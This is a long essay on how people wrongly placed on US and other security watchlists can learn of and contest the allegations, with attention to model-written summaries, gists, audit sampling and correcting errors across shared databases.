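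People who belong on a list deny it too, so a bare denial is weak evidence. A document that contradicts the claim is much stronger evidence. Suppose three in four entries of some kind are right, and 60 per cent of wrongly listed people can produce such a document, but only 2 per cent of rightly listed people can. Then only about 9 per cent of the entries contradicted by a document are right. About 88 per cent of the remaining entries are right, up from 75, so the agency also learns something when a person can't produce a document. But people can't look for the right document unless they know what the claim is.

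### Letters that confirmed nothing

In the United States, travellers who think they are wrongly on a list apply to the DHS Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP). Before 2015, if a traveller's details matched an entry, the program passed the complaint to what is now the Threat Screening Center. Its staff consulted the agency that had nominated the traveller and decided whether to keep the entry. The traveller was then notified by letter that the review was complete. The letter gave no reasons and neither confirmed nor denied that he was listed. In court, the government showed its record to the judges but not to the traveller, who could see only what he had submitted himself.

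Thirteen people, four of them military veterans, challenged this procedure in the case usually called *Latif v. Holder*. One of them, a former Marine named Ayman Latif, was living in Egypt when an airline refused to let him board. He lost $899 a month in veterans' disability benefits because he could not fly home for the required medical evaluations. He has no connection with the Guantánamo detainee of the same surname.

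In June 2014 Judge Anna Brown held that the procedure denied the plaintiffs due process. Reasonable suspicion is a low threshold, and the record contained only the government's side, so "simple factual errors" with easy explanations could go uncorrected indefinitely. Court review did not fix this, because the judges read the same one-sided record. She told the government to design a procedure that gave the plaintiffs notice and a chance to reply, but did not order it to reveal classified information.

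In October 2014 the government told seven of the 13 plaintiffs that they were not on the No Fly List and gave the other six summaries of its reasons, according to the ACLU's *Kashem et al v. Barr et al*. The seven had been in court for more than four years by then. Some of them may never have been listed, so the government's answer doesn't prove that seven entries were wrong.

### The procedure since 2015

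US citizens and permanent residents on the No Fly List now go through the stages below. The last column shows when Luis, if he qualified, could correct the sentence about Andrés.

| Stage | What happens | Luis's chance to correct the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The Center checks whether the traveller is the person on the list and whether the entry is still justified | None, because he doesn't know about the sentence |
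| First letter | TRIP tells him whether he is on the No Fly List | None |
| Second letter, if he asks for it | TRIP identifies the criterion he meets and, if security allows, summarises the unclassified reasons | He can spot the error if the summary mentions Andrés |
| Reply | He sends an explanation and documents | He can send the police complaint |
| The Center's review | The Center removes him or recommends that he stay on the list | Good, if an analyst compares his reply with the agent's note |
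| Final order | The head of TSA keeps him on, removes him or asks the Center for more | Good, if TSA has the agent's note |
| Court of appeals | Judges review the record that TSA had | Poor, if the note is missing from that record |

Most applications end at the first stage. According to Judge Pillard's dissent from Henderson (2026), in *Khalid v. Blanche*, about 98 per cent have no connection to anyone on the watchlist. The dissent also identifies a weakness near the end of the process. The majority described TSA as reviewing the person's entire file, but Pillard found nothing in the record to show that the Center routinely gives TSA all its information. TSA mainly receives what the traveller sent and what the Center passes on. The head of TSA could therefore read both the sentence about Andrés and Luis's reply without seeing the agent's note.

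Even a vague summary can be enough for someone to answer if they know what it refers to. In Khalid's No Fly List case, the D.C. Circuit cited a man named Tarhuni, who learned only that his trips to Libya in 2011 and 2012 had worried the government. He described in detail what he had done there, and the government took him off the list.

People on other parts of the watchlist still get the old kind of letter. In *Brief of Appellant*, Elhosary and Boyd (2026) represent Halil Demir, who runs a charity in the United States and believes he is on the Selectee List. They say he has applied at least five times without getting a substantive answer, although his boarding passes nearly always carry the code for extra screening. A district court dismissed his case, ruling that it lacked jurisdiction, and he has appealed. If the government made Luis a selectee, it would never have to show him the sentence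 about Andrés.

### What *Kashem* and *Elhady* decided

Four of the plaintiffs in *Latif* remained on the No Fly List and challenged the new procedure. In *Kashem v. Barr*, Fisher (2019), writing for the Ninth Circuit, set out generous disclosure rules but ruled against all four. People on the list are presumptively entitled to every reason for their listing and to the original evidence, including anything in their favour. The government may withhold a reason or a piece of evidence only if it is classified, truly affects national security, and can't be disclosed more safely, for example through an unclassified summary or to a lawyer with security clearance. The government must also explain to the court what it withheld and why less restrictive measures wouldn't be enough.

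The rule about original evidence is the most useful part for someone facing a machine-written summary. If the agent's note about Andrés is unclassified, Luis should generally receive the note itself. He could then point to the words missing from the summary without having to argue about how a language model works.

The four men lost because the judges, after reading the secret material, thought fuller disclosure had been impossible or would not have changed the result. One man's letter contained a single sentence about the government's concerns over his travel to Yemen in 2010. The judges accepted that even a summary of the evidence against him would endanger security. The government could also point out that none of the four had submitted any evidence, although three had received fairly detailed letters. The ACLU, which brought the case, objected that its clients still faced secret evidence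 and unreliable second-hand claims.

The finding that disclosure would have made no difference is the weakest part of the decision. A judge who has read only the government's file can't know what the traveller would have said in reply.

*Elhady v. Kable* (2019), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, concerned the wider watchlist. Twenty-three US citizens complained of repeated searches and detentions, which they attributed to being listed. Border officers once held Anas Elhady for more than ten hours, during which he needed emergency hospital treatment. The judge called the list's redress procedure a "black box" and held it unconstitutional, partly because the FBI shares the list with more than 18,000 law-enforcement agencies and no neutral person reviews an entry.

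The Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in March 2021. According to Halliday and Hanna's *Case Summary* (2021), the court held that extra screening and delay had not deprived the plaintiffs of any constitutionally protected liberty. It therefore didn't have to decide whether the procedure was fair, though it indicated that it was unlikely to order more safeguards. It suggested that people challenge particular stops as unreasonable searches or seizures.

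A more concrete loss may at least get a case heard. Bloomberg Law's *Air Force Veteran’s Suit Over Watchlist Status Revived on Appeal* (2025) reports that the same court let Saadiq Long continue his suit after he alleged that being listed had made him lose credentials he needed to work as a truck driver.

### The European minimum

In some kinds of case, European courts require a minimum level of disclosure even when evidence is secret. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009) concerned three men under control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects without a trial. Following a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, the House of Lords held that each man must know enough about the allegations to give his lawyers effective instructions. The government could keep its sources and detailed evidence secret. But if it disclosed only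 general assertions, and the decision depended on secret evidence, the hearing was unfair however strong that evidence looked.

Lord Phillips's reasoning counters the Ninth Circuit's finding about the four travellers. When the threshold is only reasonable suspicion, the case may rest on facts with an innocent explanation that perhaps only the suspect can give. Judges can therefore seldom be sure that disclosure would make no difference.

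"We assess that you support a terrorist organisation" would fail this test, because Luis could only deny it. "We assess that you send money to your brother Andrés, a member of the gang" would pass, because Luis could answer it and it reveals nothing about the tenant who spoke to the agent.

In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the EU Court of Justice heard the case of a man with French and Algerian citizenship whom the UK had refused to readmit on security grounds. The court held that a person in his position must always be told "the essence of the grounds". A state may withhold the evidence behind them, but only if it proves to a judge that disclosure would really harm its security.

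British courts have limited *AF (No 3)*. The Court of Appeal held in 2010 that it doesn't apply to national-security deportation appeals before SIAC. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to extend it to a discrimination claim by an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. If the UK tried to deport Luis, he might therefore be told less about the case against him than a suspect under a curfew would, although he would have more to lose.

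### What special advocates can do, and what they would need

A special advocate can read the closed material, cross-examine the government's witnesses in secret, and argue that more of the material should be open. Parliament created the role for SIAC in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights had found fault with the earlier procedure. The advocate can talk freely with the person until the closed material arrives, but then needs the tribunal's permission to ask the person a question, and the government can object. British special advocates have long complained that this rule makes questions rare, and that they can't in practice call their own expert witnesses.

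Canada introduced special advocates in 2008, after its Supreme Court struck down the earlier security certificate procedure. The advocates can see the intelligence service's whole file on the person, not just the part the ministers rely on, because of the *Charkaoui* ruling on keeping originals. In *Harkat*, the Supreme Court encouraged judges to be generous in letting the advocates communicate with the person, and it required enough disclosure for the person to instruct ordinary counsel. If the ministers can't safely disclose that much, they have to withdraw the evidence concerned.

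Luis's special advocate should interview him at length before opening the closed material. The advocate needs the full names and birth dates of Luis's relatives, the addresses where Luis has lived, and an account of the money he sends abroad. Models can confuse details of this kind, and asking about Andrés later could reveal that Andrés appears in the closed material.

To test a model's work, the advocate would also need the provenance record and the agency's full test report. A cleared reader of the original language should compare the sources with the summary, and a cleared technical expert should be able to rerun the system on the same file. Canadian law lets a judge authorise a special advocate to use other powers needed to protect the person, which could cover both specialists. In the UK, the tribunal could ask the government to pay for them. If the government refuses, the tribunal should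 give less weight to anything that only a specialist could have checked.

### What the person should learn about the AI

The agency could tell Luis most of what he needs to know in one sentence: "A computer program translated and condensed a report from one member of the public, and an officer approved the text." He would then know to question the translation and ask whether the officer had read the original. If the agency disclosed only that it "uses AI", he would not know what to check.

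The error rate matters more to the judge, who has to decide how much weight to give the text. Luis's lawyer should get it too, along with the number of files tested and the results for Spanish. The agency should give the prompts to the judge and special advocate in every case, and to Luis unless it can show how they would help someone evade detection.

EU law supports giving people an explanation they can use. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn how the system had used her data to reach its result. A formula alone would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The explanation could, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claimed that the material was a trade secret, it had to show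 it to a regulator or court, which would decide what she could see.

An agency can test whether a particular phrase led a language model to its conclusion. It could replace *mueve gente* with "drives workers to building sites" and run each version of the tip through the model fifty times. If the model assigns the smuggling category in 45 runs with the original words and in two with the replacement, the original phrase caused the model to choose that category.

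The ruling is based on the General Data Protection Regulation, so it can help someone dealing with a civilian asylum office. The directive on police data gives people access to their records but not the same right to learn the logic of an automated decision. Both laws allow states to restrict access for security reasons.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is aimed more directly at official decisions. If a decision relies on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and seriously affects a person, that person has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes some tools that police use to assess people and some used in asylum and visa cases. EU or national law can make exceptions to this right, and the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. An agency could also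 argue that a summariser is not high-risk because it does only preparatory work, but that argument fails if the system profiles people.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86 and for the rules on these high-risk systems. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027. Until then, an agency can argue that Article 86 has no high-risk system to apply to. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. For now, a lawyer will usually do better with *ZZ*, where it applies, or with a national duty to give reasons.

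### Secrecy and the risk of gaming

Secrecy has benefits. Warning suspects before listing them could let them flee or destroy evidence, and the judge in *Elhady* agreed that notice could wait until afterwards. A detailed reason can also identify an informant if only two people knew the fact it cites. But confirming that someone is on the No Fly List reveals little once an airline has refused to let them board.

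The risk that people will game a system depends on who writes the text it reads. If smugglers knew which phrases a program searched for in their messages, they could use other words, so an agency has good reason to keep those phrases secret. But Luis can't control how a neighbour words a tip, so disclosing the instruction "identify the criminal violation in this tip" would give a smuggler little help. It would also show that the system was told to assume a crime.

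The agency can therefore usually disclose the allegation, the role of the AI and the error rate while protecting informants, search terms and intercepts. If it discloses less, it should have to justify that in the particular case. If it can't disclose even the essence of the allegation, the court should decide the case without that allegation, as in Canada. This will sometimes mean giving up a true allegation to protect an informant, which could be dangerous if the threat is serious. But the security service can choose whether to protect its source or keep the listing, while Luis has no way to answer an allegation he hasn't heard.

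### When a model writes the gist

A gist is a disclosable version of closed material. Agencies may be tempted to have a language model write gists because they are short and officials have to produce many of them. But a gist must leave out the details that would let an outsider notice a mistake.

Suppose an informant reports seeing Luis hand an envelope of cash to a gang member at a petrol station in March. The file also contains the tenant's remark about the $200 a month Luis sends to Andrés. A model summarises both for Luis in one sentence: "You have made regular payments to a member of a designated terrorist organisation."

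Luis naturally thinks of his brother. He sends the transfer receipts and the police complaint showing that the gang had extorted money from Andrés. The judge, who has read the informant's report, sees that Luis hasn't mentioned the envelope and may conclude that he is avoiding the question. In fact, Luis was buying the white van second-hand from a man he barely knew, and he has the bill of sale at home. A correct gist would have read: "Earlier this year you handed cash in person to a man who belongs to the gang." This would have reminded Luis of the van, while omitting the date and the petrol station to protect the informant.

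A hurried official could make the same mistake. A model adds the risk that the blended sentence will look specific and complete, so nobody questions it. The model may also leave in a detail that exposes the informant.

An officer who knows the closed case should check each statement in the gist against the closed document behind it. The special advocate should then do the same before Luis receives the gist. Another cleared person, who has not read the closed material, should read the gist and describe the conduct it alleges. If that person describes monthly transfers to a brother, the gist is wrong and the officer should rewrite it.

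When Luis's reply arrives, the special advocate should also check that it deals with the same event as the closed material. If it doesn't, the judge should order a corrected gist and give Luis time to answer again before drawing any conclusion from what he left out.

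## Audit the system and correct the record

A corrected gist helps only Luis. Other people described in tips that contain *mueve gente* ("moves people") may have the same false allegation on file, and most of them have no lawyer and don't know that a tip exists. A watchdog can review their files without waiting for a complaint.

### Choosing the files

An audit starts with a list of every way the agency uses language models on files about people. The agency's own inventory is a starting point, but it may miss some uses. West Midlands Police, for example, denied using AI after a member of staff had searched with Copilot. Auditors should therefore also look for undeclared tools in network logs and purchase records.

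For each use, auditors, not the agency, draw files at random from the complete index. If 5 per cent of the files contain a serious unsupported statement, the chance that 59 random files are all sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent, so 59 files give auditors a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one faulty file. If only 1 per cent are faulty, they need 299 for the same chance. The last column of the table allows for auditors who overlook one faulty file in five.

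| Share of files that are faulty | Files needed if auditors spot every fault | Files needed if they overlook one faulty file in five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

The required sample size depends little on the size of the archive. If 1 per cent of files are faulty, a sample of 299 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty file in an archive of a million, and an archive of 1,000 still requires about 258. But samples this small can't measure the fault rate precisely. If one of 59 sampled files is faulty, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.04 to 9 per cent.

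A purely random sample also contains few files from small groups. Suppose an agency wrote 20,000 summaries last year, 18,000 from English tips and 2,000 from Spanish ones. Only about 30 of 300 random files would be Spanish, so auditors should draw 300 from each language. If they find three faulty English files and 24 faulty Spanish ones, the rates are 1 and 8 per cent. Pooling the two samples gives 4.5 per cent, which overstates the agency's rate because half the sampled files are Spanish. Applying each rate to its own group gives about 340 faulty summaries, or 1.7 per cent of the total. About 160 of them, nearly half, come from Spanish tips.

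Auditors should also sample extra files from cases where an error does the most harm, such as those that led to an arrest, a visa refusal or a watchlist nomination. If there are only a few hundred of these, auditors can check them all. When the system flags risks, they need to check some files it did not flag, to find the threats it missed.

Two auditors then check each file against its sources, statement by statement. They should do the same with files that officials wrote unaided, ideally from the year before the agency bought the tool. If nine of 300 human-written files and three of 300 machine-written files are faulty, the model looks better, but a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in seven.

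The files written by people may well contain many errors. In 2020 the US Justice Department's inspector general reviewed 29 FBI applications for secret surveillance warrants. Under a procedure designed to guarantee accuracy, agents have to keep files supporting each fact in an application. The FBI could not find these files for four of the applications, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements, about 20 per application on average.

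The Justice Department and the FBI later reported about 200 errors in the 29 applications and considered only four of them material. Auditors should therefore define a serious error before they start, or the agency and its critics will argue about the count. The inspector general had also chosen the applications by judgment rather than at random, so nobody can use his figures to estimate the error rate across the FBI's thousands of other applications.

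### What watchdogs have found

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes and can read classified files, published a report on the terrorist watchlist on 23 January 2025. The board found that only about 6,000 of the more than one million people on the list were Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board’s Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. The Threat Screening Center doesn't publish the size of the list, so outsiders had been relying on press estimates of about two million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist*. On the board's figures, more than 99 per cent of the people listed are foreigners, and few of them can use the fuller redress procedure for US citizens and permanent residents.

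Four days after the report came out, the White House removed two of the board's members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, according to their *Complaint* (2025). By April 2026 only Beth Williams, a Republican, was left, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The board needs three members to conduct oversight business. In November 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, was still urging a court to protect the board, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026).

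Its staff still publish reports under a policy that the full board adopted in October 2024. In an April 2026 report, they largely praised Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, and warned that the FBI might be searching the data for Americans too rarely. Civil-liberties groups dismissed the report as one member's opinion, which seems too sweeping, because a staff report that sets out its sample and counts can be checked like any other. But the missing members matter for an audit of language models, because someone has to decide which agencies to examine and what counts as a serious error, and a board with one member has nobody to dissent from those decisions.

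GAO found that US citizens and permanent residents made about 20,000 redress requests between December 2021 and September 2023, and that 289 of these concerned the watchlist.

| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the list | 88 | 31% |
| Never on the list, mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the list | 9 | 3% |

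Excluding the 21 mistaken identities, the Center removed about a third of the listed people who complained. This share doesn't measure the list's error rate, because people with good evidence may be more likely to apply and the Center also removes people who were properly listed but whose circumstances have changed. An audit of Afghans evacuated to the United States in 2021 has the same problem. Amu TV, an Afghan news outlet, reports that officials matched 55 evacuees to the watchlist and had removed 46 of them by July 2024 because there was no continuing concern. Only someone who rechecks the original nominations can tell how many of the 46 should never have been listed.

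Regular audits have been rare. GAO recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center, which holds the classified files behind most international watchlist nominations, review its own nominations of US citizens and residents every year. The agencies that commented accepted all the recommendations addressed to them, but by August 2025 they had carried out one of the 24.

Inspectors general can investigate a complaint but can only recommend changes in policy, so a report that finds Luis's entry false would not remove it. In the Netherlands, the complaints department of the Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) can order the services to destroy data. In 2022, after a complaint by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered them to destroy five bulk datasets. Dutch intelligence law also makes the services responsible for the quality of the algorithms and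 models they use, and forbids them to act against a person solely because of automated data analysis. CTIVD can therefore treat a badly tested summariser as a breach of the law.

Other watchdogs have begun with broader questions. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency is studying how the country's security bodies define, use and oversee AI. Unlike a watchdog attached to a single agency, the Review Agency can follow a file from one department to another. In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's technical advisers have published an aid for judging whether a use of AI on people's data is proportionate. It helps an official decide whether to run a model on intercepted messages, but it doesn't replace counting the errors in what the model writes.

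### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act would require police forces to do some of this checking, but it leaves out the agencies that are hardest to inspect. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so if an intelligence service and a police force buy the same summariser, the service's use is outside the Act and the police's use may be inside it. A service that also lends its system to detectives loses the exclusion for that work. It is less clear whether the Act applies if the service keeps the system and sends the police only the finished text.

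The Act's high-risk list includes law-enforcement systems that assess the reliability of evidence or profile people during an investigation. A police force using one must assign trained people to oversee it, register it in a non-public section of an EU database and keep its logs for at least six months. Six months is short for an intelligence assessment, since Luis's entry might surface three years later. Many public bodies must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Under the Act, national data-protection authorities, or similarly independent bodies, supervise these police systems.

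Because of the postponement, these duties don't start until December 2027. Since February 2025, however, the Act has banned systems that predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. The ban would not stop an officer from using a model to summarize a tip, because a tip contains allegations about what someone did.

### Following the error through the databases

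If an auditor finds the sentence that calls Andrés "a member of a designated terrorist organisation" and the Threat Screening Center takes Luis off the watchlist, other agencies will already have his listing. Henderson explains that the Center sends entries to the State Department for visas, to the border and immigration agencies, and to TSA for flights. State and local police receive alerts through the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's police database. According to the Congressional Research Service, selected foreign governments and some private companies also receive watchlist information.

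| Where a copy sits | What may remain after the Center removes Luis |
|---|---|
| The agency's case file | The model's sentence, which the next search can retrieve for a new summary |
| The National Counterterrorism Center's classified database | The allegation itself, which could support a new nomination |
| Visa, border and immigration files | An old refusal or a note of a search |
| A local police department's reports | An officer's record that the alert appeared |
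| A foreign government or private company | Whatever it copied before the removal |

Most of these readers can't judge the claim because the police database identifies the person but does not contain the intelligence behind the listing. HSToday's *FBI Should Improve Guidance for State and Local Use of Terrorist Watchlist* reports that in half of GAO's interviews with law-enforcement agencies, officials said their officers might not always know how to respond to an alert.

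Deleting the watchlist entry also does not correct its source. If the false sentence is still in the case file, a model that searches the file next year may write, "Luis has financial ties to a terrorist group." A text search for the original sentence would miss this new wording. The agency has to correct the source first, then every summary made from it, including copies in search indexes. If it has trained a model on its own files, it should check whether the model repeats the claim.

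Leaving no record of a rejected allegation can also do harm, because the next officer may not know that someone has already examined and rejected it. Agencies deal with a simpler version of this problem by adding records. According to GAO, TSA keeps a list of cleared travellers, and the border agency writes an override so that its officers stop pulling aside someone who merely resembles a listed person.

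A court ordered something similar for Rahinah Ibrahim, the Stanford student whom the government listed by mistake. In January 2014 Judge William Alsup told the government to trace her through its watchlists and records, and in each entry either delete the mistaken designation or add a plain statement that it was wrong and that nobody should rely on it. The government then had to swear that it had done so. Alsup compared derogatory watchlist information to a bad credit report that never goes away. A similar order would be a good remedy for Luis, covering the language model's sentence instead of a wrong designation, and an auditor could later test whether the agency had complied.

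No court can enforce such an order abroad. Canadian police told US agencies, without any basis, that Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, was an Islamic extremist suspected of links to al-Qaida. In 2002 US officials detained him as he changed planes in New York and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian commission of inquiry cleared him in 2006 and found that the Americans had very likely relied on the false information. Canada apologised and paid him 10.5 million Canadian dollars, but the United States kept him on its watchlist.

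An agency can't recall what it has sent, but it can log every recipient, send each one the correction and ask for written confirmation. Before it shares anything, it should mark machine-written text as such and attach the source passage if it can.

The *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act* (2025), a bill in Congress, would require monthly random audits of the Department of Homeland Security's watchlist nominations and set time limits for reporting errors to the FBI and seeking corrections, according to Congress.wiki. The text on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor would also require the department to check that information is "free from error" before each first nomination. No one could guarantee that, but the check would require someone to read the source. The bill would not cover nominations by the FBI or the CIA. It has not moved since Representative Bennie Thompson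 introduced it in August 2025, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

### Reopening every affected case

In the language example, the auditors found 24 faulty Spanish summaries among the 300 they opened. At the same rate, about 136 of the 1,700 they did not open are also faulty. Correcting only the 24 would leave most of the affected people with false records. If the fault comes from how the model handles a common phrase, the agency has to check all 2,000. At half an hour each, that is 1,000 hours, or about six months' work for one person.

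The FBI did this on a larger scale for hair evidence. For decades its examiners compared hairs under a microscope and told juries how strongly a hair from a crime scene pointed to the defendant. After DNA tests helped clear three men in Washington, D.C., whose juries had heard such testimony, the FBI and the Justice Department agreed in 2012 to review old cases with two defence organisations, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

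Their first results came in April 2015. In 268 trials, prosecutors had used examiners' testimony against the defendant, and in 257 of these (96 per cent) the examiners had overstated what the hairs could prove. Thirty-three of the 257 defendants had been sentenced to death. Of all the defendants sentenced to death in the reviewed trials, nine had already been executed and five had died of other causes on death row.

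An agency would have to copy several features of the review. Defence lawyers helped judge the transcripts, so the FBI did not judge its own work alone. The government agreed to tell defendants as well as prosecutors about the findings, to offer DNA tests, and not to argue in federal cases that defendants had complained too late. An overstated match did not prove a defendant innocent, because there was often other evidence. A faulty summary would likewise be a reason to re-examine a person's case, but would not determine the outcome.

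An earlier review shows what happens without those conditions. In 1996 the Justice Department set up a task force to examine cases involving 13 FBI laboratory examiners whose work the department's inspector general had criticised. The task force generally informed prosecutors and left them to decide whether to tell the defence. The FBI took almost five years to identify the 64 people on death row whose cases were affected. Texas executed one of them, Benjamin Boyle, in 1997 before anyone had reviewed his case, and an independent scientist later found the laboratory's analysis unsupportable.

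A review of machine-written files should begin with people in detention, people facing deportation and people on the No Fly List. With provenance records, an agency can list every summary that a particular model version wrote from Spanish-language tips, whereas the FBI had to find old transcripts one trial at a time. An agency that kept no record of the version would have to reopen everything from the period, so keeping one can save money.

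### Who may sue over a false entry

People whom an audit misses may sue, but a US federal court will hear their claims only if the false entry has caused them a concrete injury. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, added an alert to some people's reports marking their names as potential matches for a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. Its software compared only first and last names. Sergio Ramirez learned of his alert when a car dealer refused to sell to him.

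The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the 1,853 class members whose reports had gone to businesses could sue over the false alerts. The other 6,332 could not recover damages for the alerts because TransUnion had not sent their reports to anyone during the period at issue. The majority compared an unsent file to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. The Court left room for an order to prevent imminent and substantial harm. Otherwise, by this reasoning, a person whose false flag stays inside one agency may have no case in federal court until somebody acts on it, and an audit may be the only check.

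The same idea explains why Saadiq Long, the truck driver, could continue his watchlist suit. In *Long v. Bondi* (2025), the Fourth Circuit accepted as a concrete injury his allegation that TSA had held up two work credentials, one for entering secure ports and one for carrying hazardous materials. The court left it to the trial court to decide whether his claims about the wider watchlist had merit.

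The majority refused to treat the sharing of Long's status with local police as an injury. Officers in Oklahoma City had stopped him five times between November 2022 and January 2023. But the department then agreed not to stop anyone solely because of the listing, so the majority saw no substantial risk of more stops. He had also compared the sharing to the legal wrong of publicising private facts, but that requires telling the public at large, and police databases aren't public.

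Judge Roger Gregory dissented, comparing the sharing to defamation, which needs only one outside listener. He cited *TransUnion* on the harm of wrongly labelling someone a potential terrorist. Defamation is the better comparison because the complaint is that the label is false. The majority was responding to the comparison Long had made, so the next plaintiff should plead defamation as the closest parallel. That may still fail in the Fourth Circuit, because its judges also relied on an earlier ruling that disclosure to state police isn't public disclosure.

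### When the government changes the listing

The government can also try to end a lawsuit by taking the person off the list. It did this with Yonas Fikre, a US citizen who alleged that officials had put him on the No Fly List because of his race, national origin and religion. It removed him in 2016 and argued that he had nothing left to sue about, according to Justia's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). An official had sworn that the government would not relist him based on the "currently available information".

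The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue. Howe on the Court's *Supreme Court rules No Fly List dispute can go forward* (2024) reports that a defendant who stops the disputed conduct has a "formidable burden" to show that it won't resume. The official's statement did not rule out relisting Fikre later for the same improper reasons. The Hill's *Supreme Court unanimously rules against government in No Fly List case* quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch as calling the ruling "a provisional one", so the government could still end the case with better evidence.

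Luis's lawyer should ask for a sworn account of which sentence was wrong, where copies went, and what now prevents the system from writing it again. A promise alone not to relist him on current information would not stop the model from producing the same sentence from next year's search.

Whether a No Fly lawsuit survives can depend on what the plaintiff challenges and what order he seeks. The Fourth Circuit revived Long's No Fly claims because he was challenging the Threat Screening Center's reasons for listing him and wanted an order governing its future conduct. It distinguished *Moharam v. TSA* (2025), in which a man had asked an appeals court only to set aside TSA's final order. That case ended when the Center removed the man from the list, because there was no order left to set aside.

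Saad bin Khalid had the opposite problem, because TSA's No Fly order against him was still in force. The D.C. Circuit accepted that his wider watchlist listing could be harming him, through searches at land borders and delays to his wife's visa, but it barred him from contesting that listing in a district court while the order stood. The government suggested that the appeals court could hear both claims together. Henderson, writing for the majority, rejected this because the statute gives that court power over TSA and not over the Center, so no court could hear the watchlist claim in the meantime.

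The majority called this an "ordering problem" that Khalid could solve by first winning his No Fly case, which he had lost the same day. Judge Cornelia Pillard argued convincingly in dissent that the statute decides which court reviews TSA's orders but doesn't protect those orders from becoming irrelevant. The Center itself can make a TSA order pointless by removing the person, so she saw no reason why a district court could not order it to do so.

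Both opinions describe a way around the ruling. The Center reviews every listed US citizen and permanent resident twice a year, and its newest decision replaces TSA's order. Khalid can therefore sue in district court over the latest review, provided he doesn't restart the redress procedure and obtain a new TSA order. Pillard thought this made the barrier brief. But GAO had recommended that the Center set up a way to monitor whether it completes these reviews on schedule, and that recommendation was still open in August 2025. A lawyer who relies on a recent review should ask the government to prove when it took place.

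Khalid filed his first complaint in 2021, so even a successful second suit would come after years of delay. Papers, Please!'s *D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals keeps U.S. citizen on “no-fly” list* (2026), from a group that campaigns for the right to travel, notes that he will have to fly to Mexico or Canada and cross by land whenever he visits the United States. It supports the Freedom to Travel Act, a bill that would take TSA's orders out of the special review statute. District courts could then hear challenges to both lists together, with witnesses and evidence beyond the file that TSA selects.
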